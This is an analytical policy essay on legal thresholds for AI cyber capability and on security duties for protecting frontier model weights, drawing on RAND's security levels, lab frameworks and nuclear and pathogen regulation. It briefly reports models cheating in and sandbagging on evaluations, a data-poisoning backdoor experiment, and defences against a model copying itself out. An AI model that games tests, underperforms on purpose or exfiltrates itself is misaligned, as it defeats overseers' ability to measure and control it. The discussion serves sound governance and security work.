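Ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If three of the ten succeed, the estimated rate is 30%, but a standard 95% interval extends from about 7% to 65%, assuming the runs are independent and equally likely to succeed. The interval excludes rates so low that three or more successes would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and rates so high that three or fewer successes would be that rare.

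When every run fails, the calculation is shorter. The chance that all *n* runs fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the upper limit is the value of *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.025

For ten runs, this gives *p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/10), or about 31%. A model that fails all ten could still have a nearly one in three chance of succeeding on each attempt.

The table applies the same method to the published results. The figures for the later version of Mythos Preview come from Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

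| Range | Model | Full successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

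The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence that the later version was better, because the scores of two equally able models would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time.

A threshold should therefore depend on the upper limit of the interval instead of the observed rate. Suppose a law covered any model with at least a 10% chance of taking over a certain network. To show that its model was below that threshold, a developer would need 36 runs without a success. A 5% threshold would require 72 such runs, and a 1% threshold would require 368. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 36 runs would cost about $6,000. Failed runs may cost more, because the model keeps trying until its budget runs out, but a frontier developer could still afford them.

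The threshold also has to be low, because attackers can try again. A model with a 7% success rate has a 77% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. The first failures might raise an alarm on a closely monitored network, but an attacker who doesn't care which company they breach can target a different one each time.

But testing a model on one network, however many times, can't show how it would do on another. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on Zero Energy, so it would very likely succeed there again. To estimate what share of real companies' networks it could beat, AISI would need to test it on many networks with different equipment and different mistakes. With a fixed testing budget, a regulator would learn more from ten runs on each of ten networks than from a hundred runs on one.

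### The thresholds labs have set themselves

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, either by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

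At the High capability level, OpenAI's written rules require certain security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. At the Critical level, they require OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

These definitions depend heavily on the words "hardened", "many" and "reasonably", none of which is defined numerically. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes High as including working zero-day attacks on "well-defended systems", which sounds close to Critical.

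The ambiguity mattered within months. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, a model in development. By 1 September it had decided that Astra was Critical, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. In expert-led tests, the model took over a computer when a hardened browser opened a web page, and it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control. Irregular, by contrast, found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

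The two findings can both be correct if Irregular's "fully hardened" targets were harder than OpenAI's hardened ones. A statute that used "hardened" without defining it would leave a court to decide what it means. The statute could instead refer to a published specification for the target, covering details such as how recent its patches are, which protections are switched on and whether anyone is monitoring it.

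OpenAI's announcement of 7 August also offers a useful model for a legal standard. The company tightened security, and paused internal work that did not meet the new controls, as soon as it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. This approach puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is below the Critical level, as the interval calculation would. But OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, on the advice of an internal group, and could have decided otherwise.

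Google's company-wide *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind follows, defines a Critical Capability Level as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. For cyber, the risk is that a model will assist "in the development, preparation, and/or execution of a cyber attack". Google also sets an alert threshold below each critical level, so that it has a warning before a model reaches that level. This is a sensible safety margin, but if a model sets off the alert and Google judges it to be still far from the critical level, the company may move the alert. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier of Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less severe risks, and it did not include cyber.

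Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was not decisive in the clearest case so far. The company withheld Mythos Preview but maintained that the policy had not required it to. Whatever cyber commitments the policy contained in April, they did not forbid the general release of a model that could take control of patched software, so a company that wanted to sell the model could have done so and still complied.

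### How a dangerous model can pass

A test that gives a model poor tools will understate what the model can do. Anthropic's *Cyber toolkits* describes experiments in which older models used Incalmo, software that helps a language model carry out attacks, to complete multi-stage attacks in nine of ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. A thief could add such software to a stolen model in an afternoon. Mandatory tests should therefore use the best tools that a capable attacker could get, with a token budget to match. The budget matters a good deal. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the 2.5 million that AISI allowed in one of its main measures of progress.

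That measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes reliably. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace it grows about 2.4 times in six months, so a developer that tests twice a year would need to set its alert at about 40% of the level it considers dangerous. Even this margin could be too small, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the February trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that nobody yet knows whether they mark a new trend or a single jump.

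Tests can also come too late. Google requires a full assessment before a model's first external release, although it checks versions during development and can waive the assessment for a small group of trusted testers. But a model's weights are worth stealing long before release. When OpenAI learned in early August that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra, staff were already using the model for internal work, which OpenAI then paused. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, a model must now pass a test before internal use, but that test measures alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. A security duty needs a test of hacking ability before internal use or earlier, at intervals during training. Until the first results arrive, the lab should protect the model as though it were at least as capable as its predecessor.

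Models also sometimes cheat, which can inflate their scores. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so testers have to read the records of a run before accepting its score. Models can instead sandbag, which means doing worse in a test than they would in real use. OpenAI proposes in its framework that testers either find a way to draw out the model's full ability or assume a cautious upper bound.

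Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. By April, Mythos Preview had mostly exhausted Anthropic's internal benchmarks, so the company moved on to looking for undiscovered flaws in real software. By August, Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known vulnerabilities. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of them in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that had become public between June and August. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the score on the new version as 39.0%. The drop may reflect memorised answers on the original test, harder flaws in the new one, or both. The lower score is not reassuring, because during the test the model found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

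The cybersecurity test Zero Energy took five months to build and was beaten in one round of testing. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A statute that named a particular test would soon be out of date. The law could instead name the ability and let the regulator replace the tests. It could also treat any model that fully solves the current test as over the legal threshold until a harder test shows otherwise.

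### The classified benchmark

The US government has chosen to keep its threshold secret. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump issued on 2 June 2026, gave three departments 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models. The departments are the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model".

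The director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others. The order is less clear about who decides whether a model meets it. Developers may "engage the Federal Government" to find out while a model is under development, but the order does not require any named official to answer.

Lawyers at Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), consider this section the most consequential part of the order for AI developers, but the section creates no duty to protect a covered model's weights. The designation leads to a voluntary framework, in which the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners get the model. The order also rules out using the section to create a mandatory licence. A legislator who wanted the threshold to trigger a security duty would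 have to create that duty in a separate law.

The deadline was 1 August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. It is unclear whether the benchmark was in use by early December, and the order does not require the agencies to announce that they have finished it. Some American testing was evidently planned by September. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic that month to withhold their latest models from British testers until American testers had finished. Those American tests may not have involved the classified process.

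Secrecy has advantages. If the tasks were public, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would become meaningless, as may have happened with ExploitBench. A realistic test may also contain attack methods that the NSA would rather not publish. But a company that disputes a designation cannot challenge evidence it has not seen, and outsiders cannot tell how many times the NSA ran each model or whether the director moved the threshold to suit a favoured firm.

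Anthropic partly solves a similar problem by publishing a short digital fingerprint of each of several vulnerability reports that it cannot safely release until the flaws are patched. When it later releases a report, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the text has not changed. An agency could publish fingerprints of its tasks and scoring rules before testing begins, then show the originals to inspectors or a court if a developer appeals. The fingerprints would show only that the tasks and rules had not changed, so someone with a security clearance would still have to judge their quality.

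The agency could publish the rest immediately: the number of runs, the token budget, the tools, whether the network had defenders, and the interval around each result. The British and American institutes have already published findings from a joint cyber test of a Chinese model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, which the executive order requires the benchmark's designers to consult.

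## How strong a lab's security must be

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the law has to specify how well the lab must guard it. Many proposals use the five-level scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The scale rates a lab by the strongest attacker it is likely to stop, so a regulator can set a goal before settling the technical details.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and national security agencies. They listed 38 ways to steal model weights and estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. They assigned each control to the lowest security level meant to stop attackers who could realistically use the method it blocks. Eight of the methods were probably feasible only for states or attackers of similar ability, so a company that has worried only about criminals may have no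 defence against those methods.

| Level | Attackers the lab can probably stop | Some controls that mark the step | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor login, commercial security products | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, a watch on every copy, outside security reviews | Not specified |
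| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Central weight storage, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | 8 |

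Each security level includes the requirements of all the levels below it, so a lab that has installed several SL4 controls but leaves a copy of its weights on a researcher's laptop has not met even the SL2 benchmark.

RAND's experts largely agreed about the two lowest security levels but disagreed deeply about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a legislator who copied them into a statute would be using them for more than RAND intended.

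The lists also date from 2024, and attackers have improved since. RAND's experts disagreed about who had direct access to large numbers of zero-days, an ability they associated mainly with states. A criminal group with one of the models that broke into Zero Energy might now come close to having that ability. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by Nevo, one of the RAND study's leaders, predicts that AI will strengthen less well-funded attackers in this way. A lab could therefore drop a level without changing anything, because the criminals SL3 is supposed to stop have become more dangerous. A law that requires SL3 should define it by the attackers a lab must stop, and let the regulator update the controls.

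### The controls and the thefts they prevent

An attacker needs to steal only the worst-guarded copy of the weights, so labs should start by keeping fewer copies. At SL2 the weights stay on servers, and at SL3 a central system manages them on dedicated machines. This prevents attackers from stealing a forgotten backup or a copy that someone made for an experiment. Researchers' laptops still sometimes held weights in 2025, according to *Security*, a talk about data centres by a leader of the SL5 Task Force, which drafts standards for the top security level.

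The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some wanted the number in the low tens, and others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. The number matters less if researchers use a restricted interface, which lets them run or modify the model without reading the whole file. Neither a dishonest employee nor a hacker who has taken over an honest employee's computer can then copy the weights.

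Limits on outgoing data exploit the size of the file. If the weights take up *S* bytes, the outgoing connection carries *B* bytes a second, and a thief can use a share *f* of it unnoticed, copying them takes

*T* = *S* / (*fB*)

seconds. A trillion weights at two bytes each make 2 terabytes. An uncapped connection of one gigabit a second could carry that in about four and a half hours. Suppose the lab instead caps the connection at 4.5 megabytes a second, which is roughly enough for a million tokens of text. A thief who could hide in 1% of the traffic would need 17 months. Storing each weight in half a byte, a common way to make models cheaper to run, would cut that to about four months.

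The cap still works against an intruder who has got past every other defense, as long as the intruder can't change it, which is why SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether rate limits were extremely useful or both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Judging by the arithmetic, each side seems right about a different kind of model, because a lab with more customers needs a higher cap. The cap can be very tight for a model that only the lab's own staff use, but must be much looser for one that serves millions of people.

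Requiring approval from two people stops an attacker who has only one corrupt or frightened employee, or one stolen password. This protection is strongest when the lab splits a cryptographic key between the two people, so that neither can act alone even with full control of a computer. They could still collude, but vetting makes that less likely. Background checks and continued monitoring also make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to place a candidate in the company or to bribe or blackmail an existing employee. At SL4, RAND would have labs occasionally test employees' integrity and also vet investors, because an attacker can gain influence through the people who fund a company.

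A network isolated from the internet keeps out remote intruders, because a zero-day is of little use to someone who can't reach the machine. Malware can still get in by other routes. Stuxnet reached Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection, probably on a USB drive.

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but the chips have to decrypt them to compute with them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the hardware that even the machine's administrator cannot read. It would stop a dishonest employee of the cloud company, or a hacker in control of the host computer, from reading them there. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that it was the next big step. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what most needed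 doing. Confidential computing came fourth in importance. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, which no lab can supply for itself, came first.

Physical security protects against the remaining routes of attack, which are break-ins, planted devices and eavesdropping on the electromagnetic signals that computers give off. RAND notes that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. At SL2, a lab has guards at the door, and by SL3 staff also sweep the premises for unauthorised devices.

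### Where the labs stand

In September 2024, Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company met SL3. Anthropic tightened its controls in May 2025, when it adopted what it calls AI Safety Level 3. The measures included limits on outgoing data, two-party authorisation and control over the software on staff computers. Anthropic intended them to protect model weights from non-state attackers.

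*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a review of the companies' claims from the same year, guessed that OpenAI's security was slightly above SL2. OpenAI had not said which attackers it could stop. Google DeepMind said it had reached SL2. The review found that claim entirely credible but considered SL2 inadequate for the models Google DeepMind had.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier companies at roughly SL3 by mid-2026. It credited Anthropic with one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run, and with partial progress on another, because the company limited outgoing data through its network but not yet in hardware. The assessments that the Financial Times reported in December are consistent with these findings.

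These estimates suggest that the leading labs gained about one level in two years, but the evidence is weak. One estimate was offered as a guess, different people made the estimates using different methods, and none is a published audit against RAND's lists. A company's overall level also depends on its weakest point, which is hard for outsiders to find.

Known lapses confirm that security is uneven. In March 2026 a misconfigured website system revealed information about Mythos Preview before Anthropic meant to announce it, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Neither mistake exposed any weights, but monitoring for bad configurations is an SL2 measure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's disclosures, notes that the company's review of logged activity did not yet cover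 all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. An insider outside that review is the kind of attacker SL3 is meant to stop.

### A draft standard for SL5

RAND concluded in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. Its participants include lab executives, data centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

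Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote the group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which is dated March 2026 and was published more widely in May. They thank security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though contributors don't necessarily endorse the draft. The standard is meant to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion.

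The draft builds on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency. The catalogue leaves many blanks for each organisation to fill in. For each control it covers, the draft reprints the official text, fills in some of the blanks and adds what SL5 requires. For instance, one control requires two people to approve actions that each organisation chooses. The draft emphasises actions that involve the most dangerous models or their encryption keys. For work on model weights, one of the two people must come from the highest of five vetting tiers. The draft's building rules come from ICD 705, the US directive on rooms for handling intelligence secrets.

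Under this design, staff and AI agents work on a network with no outside connection, which can span several buildings. Within it, "Weight Enclaves" hold the most dangerous models, each in a single building. Only reviewed and cryptographically signed code can run in an enclave, so researchers can't log in and experiment with code. Results leave through a connection too slow to carry off the weights in any useful time. Staff have to carry encrypted disks to move a model to another enclave. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might rule out training one model across several sites.

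Several of the requirements take years to meet:

- The rooms need unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, interlocking doors and shielding against radio signals. Builders have to plan most of this before construction.
- AI chips must be able to refuse access to the computer that hosts them. Manufacturers have to design that in before production. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's main processor for part of this protection.
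- Companies can question staff as thoroughly as the government questions applicants for clearance, but can check the answers only against sources open to private firms. The draft leaves open whether any lab can reach SL5 without government vetting.
- Labs must screen incoming data for material planted to corrupt a model. Nobody can yet do this reliably against a skilled attacker, so a lab can't fix the problem simply by spending more.

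The draft would need substantial changes before a legislator could give it legal force. Under the draft, each company decides which of its models need SL5 protection, and its own security chief certifies the rooms. A regulator or an independent auditor would have to make both decisions instead. This first version also covers only the requirements with long lead times.

The isolated network has no publicly accessible parts, so a lab that had to keep a model there could use it internally but could not sell access over the internet. The defenders in a programme like Project Glasswing would lose access too. RAND's own version of SL5 exempts weights in commercial use from complete isolation and recommends new tamper-resistant hardware for them. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked such a module eighth in importance, so for now it remains a research project.

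### Which ability should require which level

RAND leaves others to decide which models need which level, and the published recommendations differ by as much as three levels. In 2025, Google DeepMind's framework recommended SL2 for the first models that could seriously help someone cause harm. It reserved SL4 for models able to do AI research with almost no human involvement. The SL5 Standard is also meant mainly for labs close to automating their own research, but it calls for SL5.

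Anthropic now recommends stronger security than it used to. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3 of the company's policy names SL4 as the goal for the industry and would extend insider protections to guard against even the chief executive. This advice is for every company, and the table of contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists such recommendations separately from the company's own roadmap. OpenAI's framework doesn't tie its High or Critical threshold to a RAND level.

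*Closing the AI Security Gap* ties the required security level to where a lab uses the model. It would require enough security to stop the attackers SL4 is designed to stop for any internal model that poses more risk than the company's best public one. Such models include versions without safeguards, versions that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, and versions tuned for hacking. Some are never evaluated because the company has no plans to release them. OpenAI's rules for Critical models apply even to models that nobody outside the company will ever use, but an internal model that falls just short of Critical might get no extra protection. A rule based on internal risk would close that gap, provided the lab keeps a complete list of its models.

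Much of the disagreement comes from different views of what a thief would gain. A model that can automate AI research could help a rival state overtake the country it stole the model from, so the proposals reserve their highest security levels for such models. A stolen hacking model most helps people who can't already hack well. Leading states have had skilled hackers for decades. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 alone, according to documents reported at the time. On this view, SL3 is enough for a hacking model because it keeps the model from criminals.

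A state that stole a model might lose it, or hand it to criminals who work for the state. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which by RAND's count infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, used an exploit that the NSA had developed and then lost. Even a state with excellent hackers has a limited number of them, but it could run thousands of copies of a stolen model at once.

SL3 looks like the minimum for a model that can reliably write working exploits. SL4 is a reasonable requirement for models that can take over hardened networks, as GPT-6.2 Astra has. It would be odd to reserve SL4 for automated research when such a model already exists. No lab could meet SL4 immediately, so the law could set a date for it and meanwhile require the measures that labs can already take.

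### How to write the duty

Legislators face some of the same choices here as in other kinds of security law. A statute can prescribe controls, specify what kind of attacker the lab must be able to stop, or require only "reasonable" security.

Prescribed controls are the easiest to check. A regulator can see whether two people must approve any copying of a model, but not whether a spy would fail to steal it. RAND observes that, given a list of required controls, staff may focus on the items on it instead of the organisation's real weaknesses. Lists also go out of date. A requirement to install every patch within 30 days might have looked strict in 2024, but it is lax once a model can turn a patch into an exploit overnight.

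A rule requiring "reasonable" security never needs amending, and it leaves room for companies that work in unusual ways. But a lab learns what "reasonable" means only when a court decides, most likely after an irreversible theft. If every frontier company is at SL3, each can argue that SL3 is reasonable. American courts don't have to accept this argument. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held a tugboat owner liable because two of its tugs lacked working radios, although few tugs carried them. Still, a judge would have to be confident that better protection for weights was available at an acceptable cost, and much of the evidence would be secret.

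A law that names the attackers a lab must be able to stop fits its purpose best, and nuclear regulators already do something similar. Anthropic's own policy shows how this can go wrong. Shortly before the company had to meet its security standard in 2025, it narrowed the group of insiders the standard covered. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* presumes that Anthropic couldn't meet the original standard, and objects that many outside attackers can hack an insider's account and get the same access.

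Another dispute was about cloud companies. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a lab's weights are at most as safe as the companies that host them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies, which the post takes to include spies employed by Anthropic's hosts. The post infers that Anthropic probably couldn't stop them, but doesn't identify an actual theft. Its point about hosts is still sound, and a statute should specify whether staff at cloud companies count as insiders, outsiders or neither.

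If the law requires labs to withstand a particular attacker, such as a foreign state, regulators will still need to use a lab's controls as evidence that it complies, because nobody can commission a real attack by a foreign state as a test. The most workable arrangement is for the statute to name the attacker and the regulator to publish a list of controls. A lab that adopts the list would be presumed to comply, but it could use another method if it showed that the method blocks the same route of attack.

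The drafter must also decide whether the duty covers tampering as well as theft. An intruder who can reach the weights may prefer to alter them, for example so that the model writes insecure code for certain customers. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, found no security levels for tampering equivalent to RAND's levels for theft. They cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. In its June 2026 proposal for a law, Anthropic (2026) counts both theft and malicious modification of weights as critical incidents.

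Research ideas are harder still to protect, because an employee can give one away in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes a separate five-level scale for them and lists 44 routes of attack. A security law could reasonably require labs to guard against tampering, since many of the same controls help. Extending the law to research ideas would regulate ordinary conversation between scientists, and the benefit is much less certain.

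### The EU Code and American defence contracts

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, specifies what that means for companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the act.

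The Code requires each signatory to set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the signatory expects. An appendix lists measures such as a register of every place that holds unreleased weights, encryption, confidential computing, background checks, and defences against a model that tries to copy itself out of the signatory's systems. A signatory can depart from the list if its alternative achieves the same objective. The duty does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption is sensible because a thief could download the more capable model instead.

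This is close to the arrangement that would work best in a statute, except that the company chooses which attackers it must defend against. The minimum is roughly SL3. A lab that doesn't expect a foreign intelligence service to target it could leave states off its list, although the leading labs could hardly claim this credibly. Following the Code's structure also doesn't guarantee safety. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, wrote a template for company policies based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter, and stated that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

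American contracting law requires defence contractors that handle the government's sensitive but unclassified data to follow NIST SP 800-171, which has 110 requirements in the version that contracts use. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification checks whether they do. RAND includes both in SL3. But the rules apply only to the systems that hold the government's data, so a lab could keep an army's documents on a certified network and its own model weights on another network that no inspector sees.

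Congress began to address this in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering insiders, supply chains, tampering and theft, and to build on existing schemes such as the certification programme. The Pentagon would then write the requirements into its contracts. This lets the United States impose detailed security rules without a general AI statute, and the government can refuse to buy from a lab that won't comply.

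The American approach can be more specific than the EU Code and carries a direct commercial penalty, but it applies only to companies that want defence contracts. A lab with plenty of private customers might refuse a contract if the controls were expensive. Because a purchasing rule applies to what the government buys, it may also miss a lab's unreleased models.

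## Applying the rules for dangerous weapons research to AI labs

Some American security rules bind private organisations whether or not they sell to the government. A university must register with the federal government to keep live anthrax, and a company that makes reactor fuel from weapons-grade uranium needs a licence, armed guards and regular inspections. These rules apply before anything goes wrong, because the harm could be enormous and the culprit might be untraceable or unable to pay for it. The same reasoning supports similar rules for model weights that a thief could use to break into well-defended networks, whoever owns the weights.

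Belfield's argument draws on nuclear energy. Frontier training needs huge, visible and expensive sites, and many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. By comparison, each dual-use item that nuclear exporting countries control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) takes as its model the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and nuclear material. Reactors must have features that prevent accidents, and a licence for an AI developer could likewise require isolated computers and defences against theft. The paper also treats the secrecy of atomic research as a precedent for classifying some AI research.

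Critics doubt that restrictions can contain something so easy to copy. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that limits on openly published weights push people towards tools and countries with less oversight. Gomes would build the controls into the chips, under an international body similar to the nuclear inspectorate. Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, though they favour better regulation at home. These objections mainly concern controls on who may have AI at all. A duty to guard the weights of an unpublished model is narrower, and a legislator could borrow only parts of the weapons rules for it.

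### Pathogens

The Select Agent Program governs the possession of pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run it. Congress gave it most of its present form in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators. The earlier rules had covered only transfers, so a laboratory that already had anthrax could keep it without telling the government.

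The rules on human health are in Part 73 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They cover a list of agents and toxins, including Ebola virus, the plague bacterium and botulinum toxin. Officials must review the list at least every two years, considering how badly an agent affects people, how contagious it is and whether treatments or vaccines exist. The rules cover toxins only above a set amount, such as one milligram of botulinum toxin per lead researcher. They cover living agents in any amount, since a laboratory can grow more from a trace. The list also includes genetic material that can produce an infectious form of certain viruses.

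Anyone who keeps a listed agent must register, apart from a few exempt users. A registration covers particular agents, rooms and kinds of work, lasts at most three years, and makes a named official responsible for compliance. Everyone with access must be approved after an FBI check and renew that approval at least every three years. The law excludes unlawful drug users, people convicted of serious crimes and several other groups. It also excludes nationals of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents.

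The most dangerous agents are in a group called Tier 1. Holders of these agents must assess whether each person is reliable before granting access and afterwards. They must also put at least three barriers between an intruder and the agent. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, unless the barriers would delay an intruder until they arrive.

Inspectors may arrive without warning and copy any records. A laboratory that loses an agent must notify the programme and the police immediately and file a full report within seven days, even if it has found the agent by then. Some experiments need separate approval because of what they might create, such as a pathogen that resists the drugs doctors use against it.

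The programme has had serious failures. In 2015 the Pentagon found that an Army laboratory in Utah had for about a decade been shipping live anthrax that its staff believed they had killed.

### Nuclear material

The NRC's security rules describe the attackers that a licensee must be able to stop, known as the design basis threat. For theft of the most sensitive material, these are well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may split into several teams. They may have help from an insider and may attack the site's computers. The NRC shares some details, such as the number of attackers, only with people who need them. Mock attackers test the guards at each nuclear power plant at least once every three years.

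Under another NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.13, reactor operators don't have to design a plant to withstand an attack by "an enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or someone else. The government is responsible for defence against hostile states.

How strictly a site must guard its material depends on how much it has. The NRC sets the main threshold in 10 CFR 73.2, which the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, reproduces. The formula, which NRC's *Formula quantity* gives in full, is

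grams = (grams of uranium-235) + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

Uranium-235 counts toward the total only if it makes up at least 20% of the uranium. Plutonium and uranium-233 count for more per gram because a bomb needs less of them. The strictest rules apply to a total of 5,000 grams or more, called a "formula quantity" or Category I quantity.

Suppose a site has 1,000 grams of uranium-235 and 1,700 grams of plutonium. The plutonium counts as 2.5 × 1,700 = 4,250 grams, so the total is 5,250 grams, above the 5,000-gram threshold. Neither material alone would exceed the threshold. If the site sent 200 grams of plutonium elsewhere, its total would fall to 4,750 grams and less strict rules would apply.

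The accounting rules in the eCFR use the same formula to define a "formula kilogram", so inspectors can express a mixed stock as one number. Licensees measure what they receive, use and ship, then investigate any shortfall, which can reveal a theft that nobody saw.

### Secret weapons data

Classification protects knowledge instead of material. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about how to design nuclear weapons or produce the material for them is Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted without an official having to classify it first. The definition makes no exception for information that a private researcher develops independently.

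A company that handles classified information needs a clearance for its facility, approved storage and limits on the influence of any foreign owners. Each employee with access needs a personal clearance, granted after a government investigation, and a reason to see that particular information. Foreign nationals can rarely get access, and then only to limited material.

Classification is much harder to defend when the government uses it to stop publication. In 1979 a judge temporarily barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, although its writer had used unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after others published similar information. Mark and Scher expect a ban on publishing AI research to face the same constitutional test, under which the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think free-speech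 law probably protects algorithms but not weights. A law that requires labs to guard weights would therefore be easier to defend than one that tries to keep ideas secret.

### Copies, grams and defenders

Nuclear accounting works because stealing plutonium reduces the amount left at the site. But copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so no inventory check would reveal the theft.

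Pathogens are a closer match for model weights because a thief can take a drop of culture without noticeably reducing the stock, then grow more. The Select Agent rules address this by covering any quantity of a living agent, restricting who can access it and requiring a record of every transfer. AI labs could similarly keep a register of every copy of their weights, but they would still have to guard against theft over a network, which is not a risk with physical samples.

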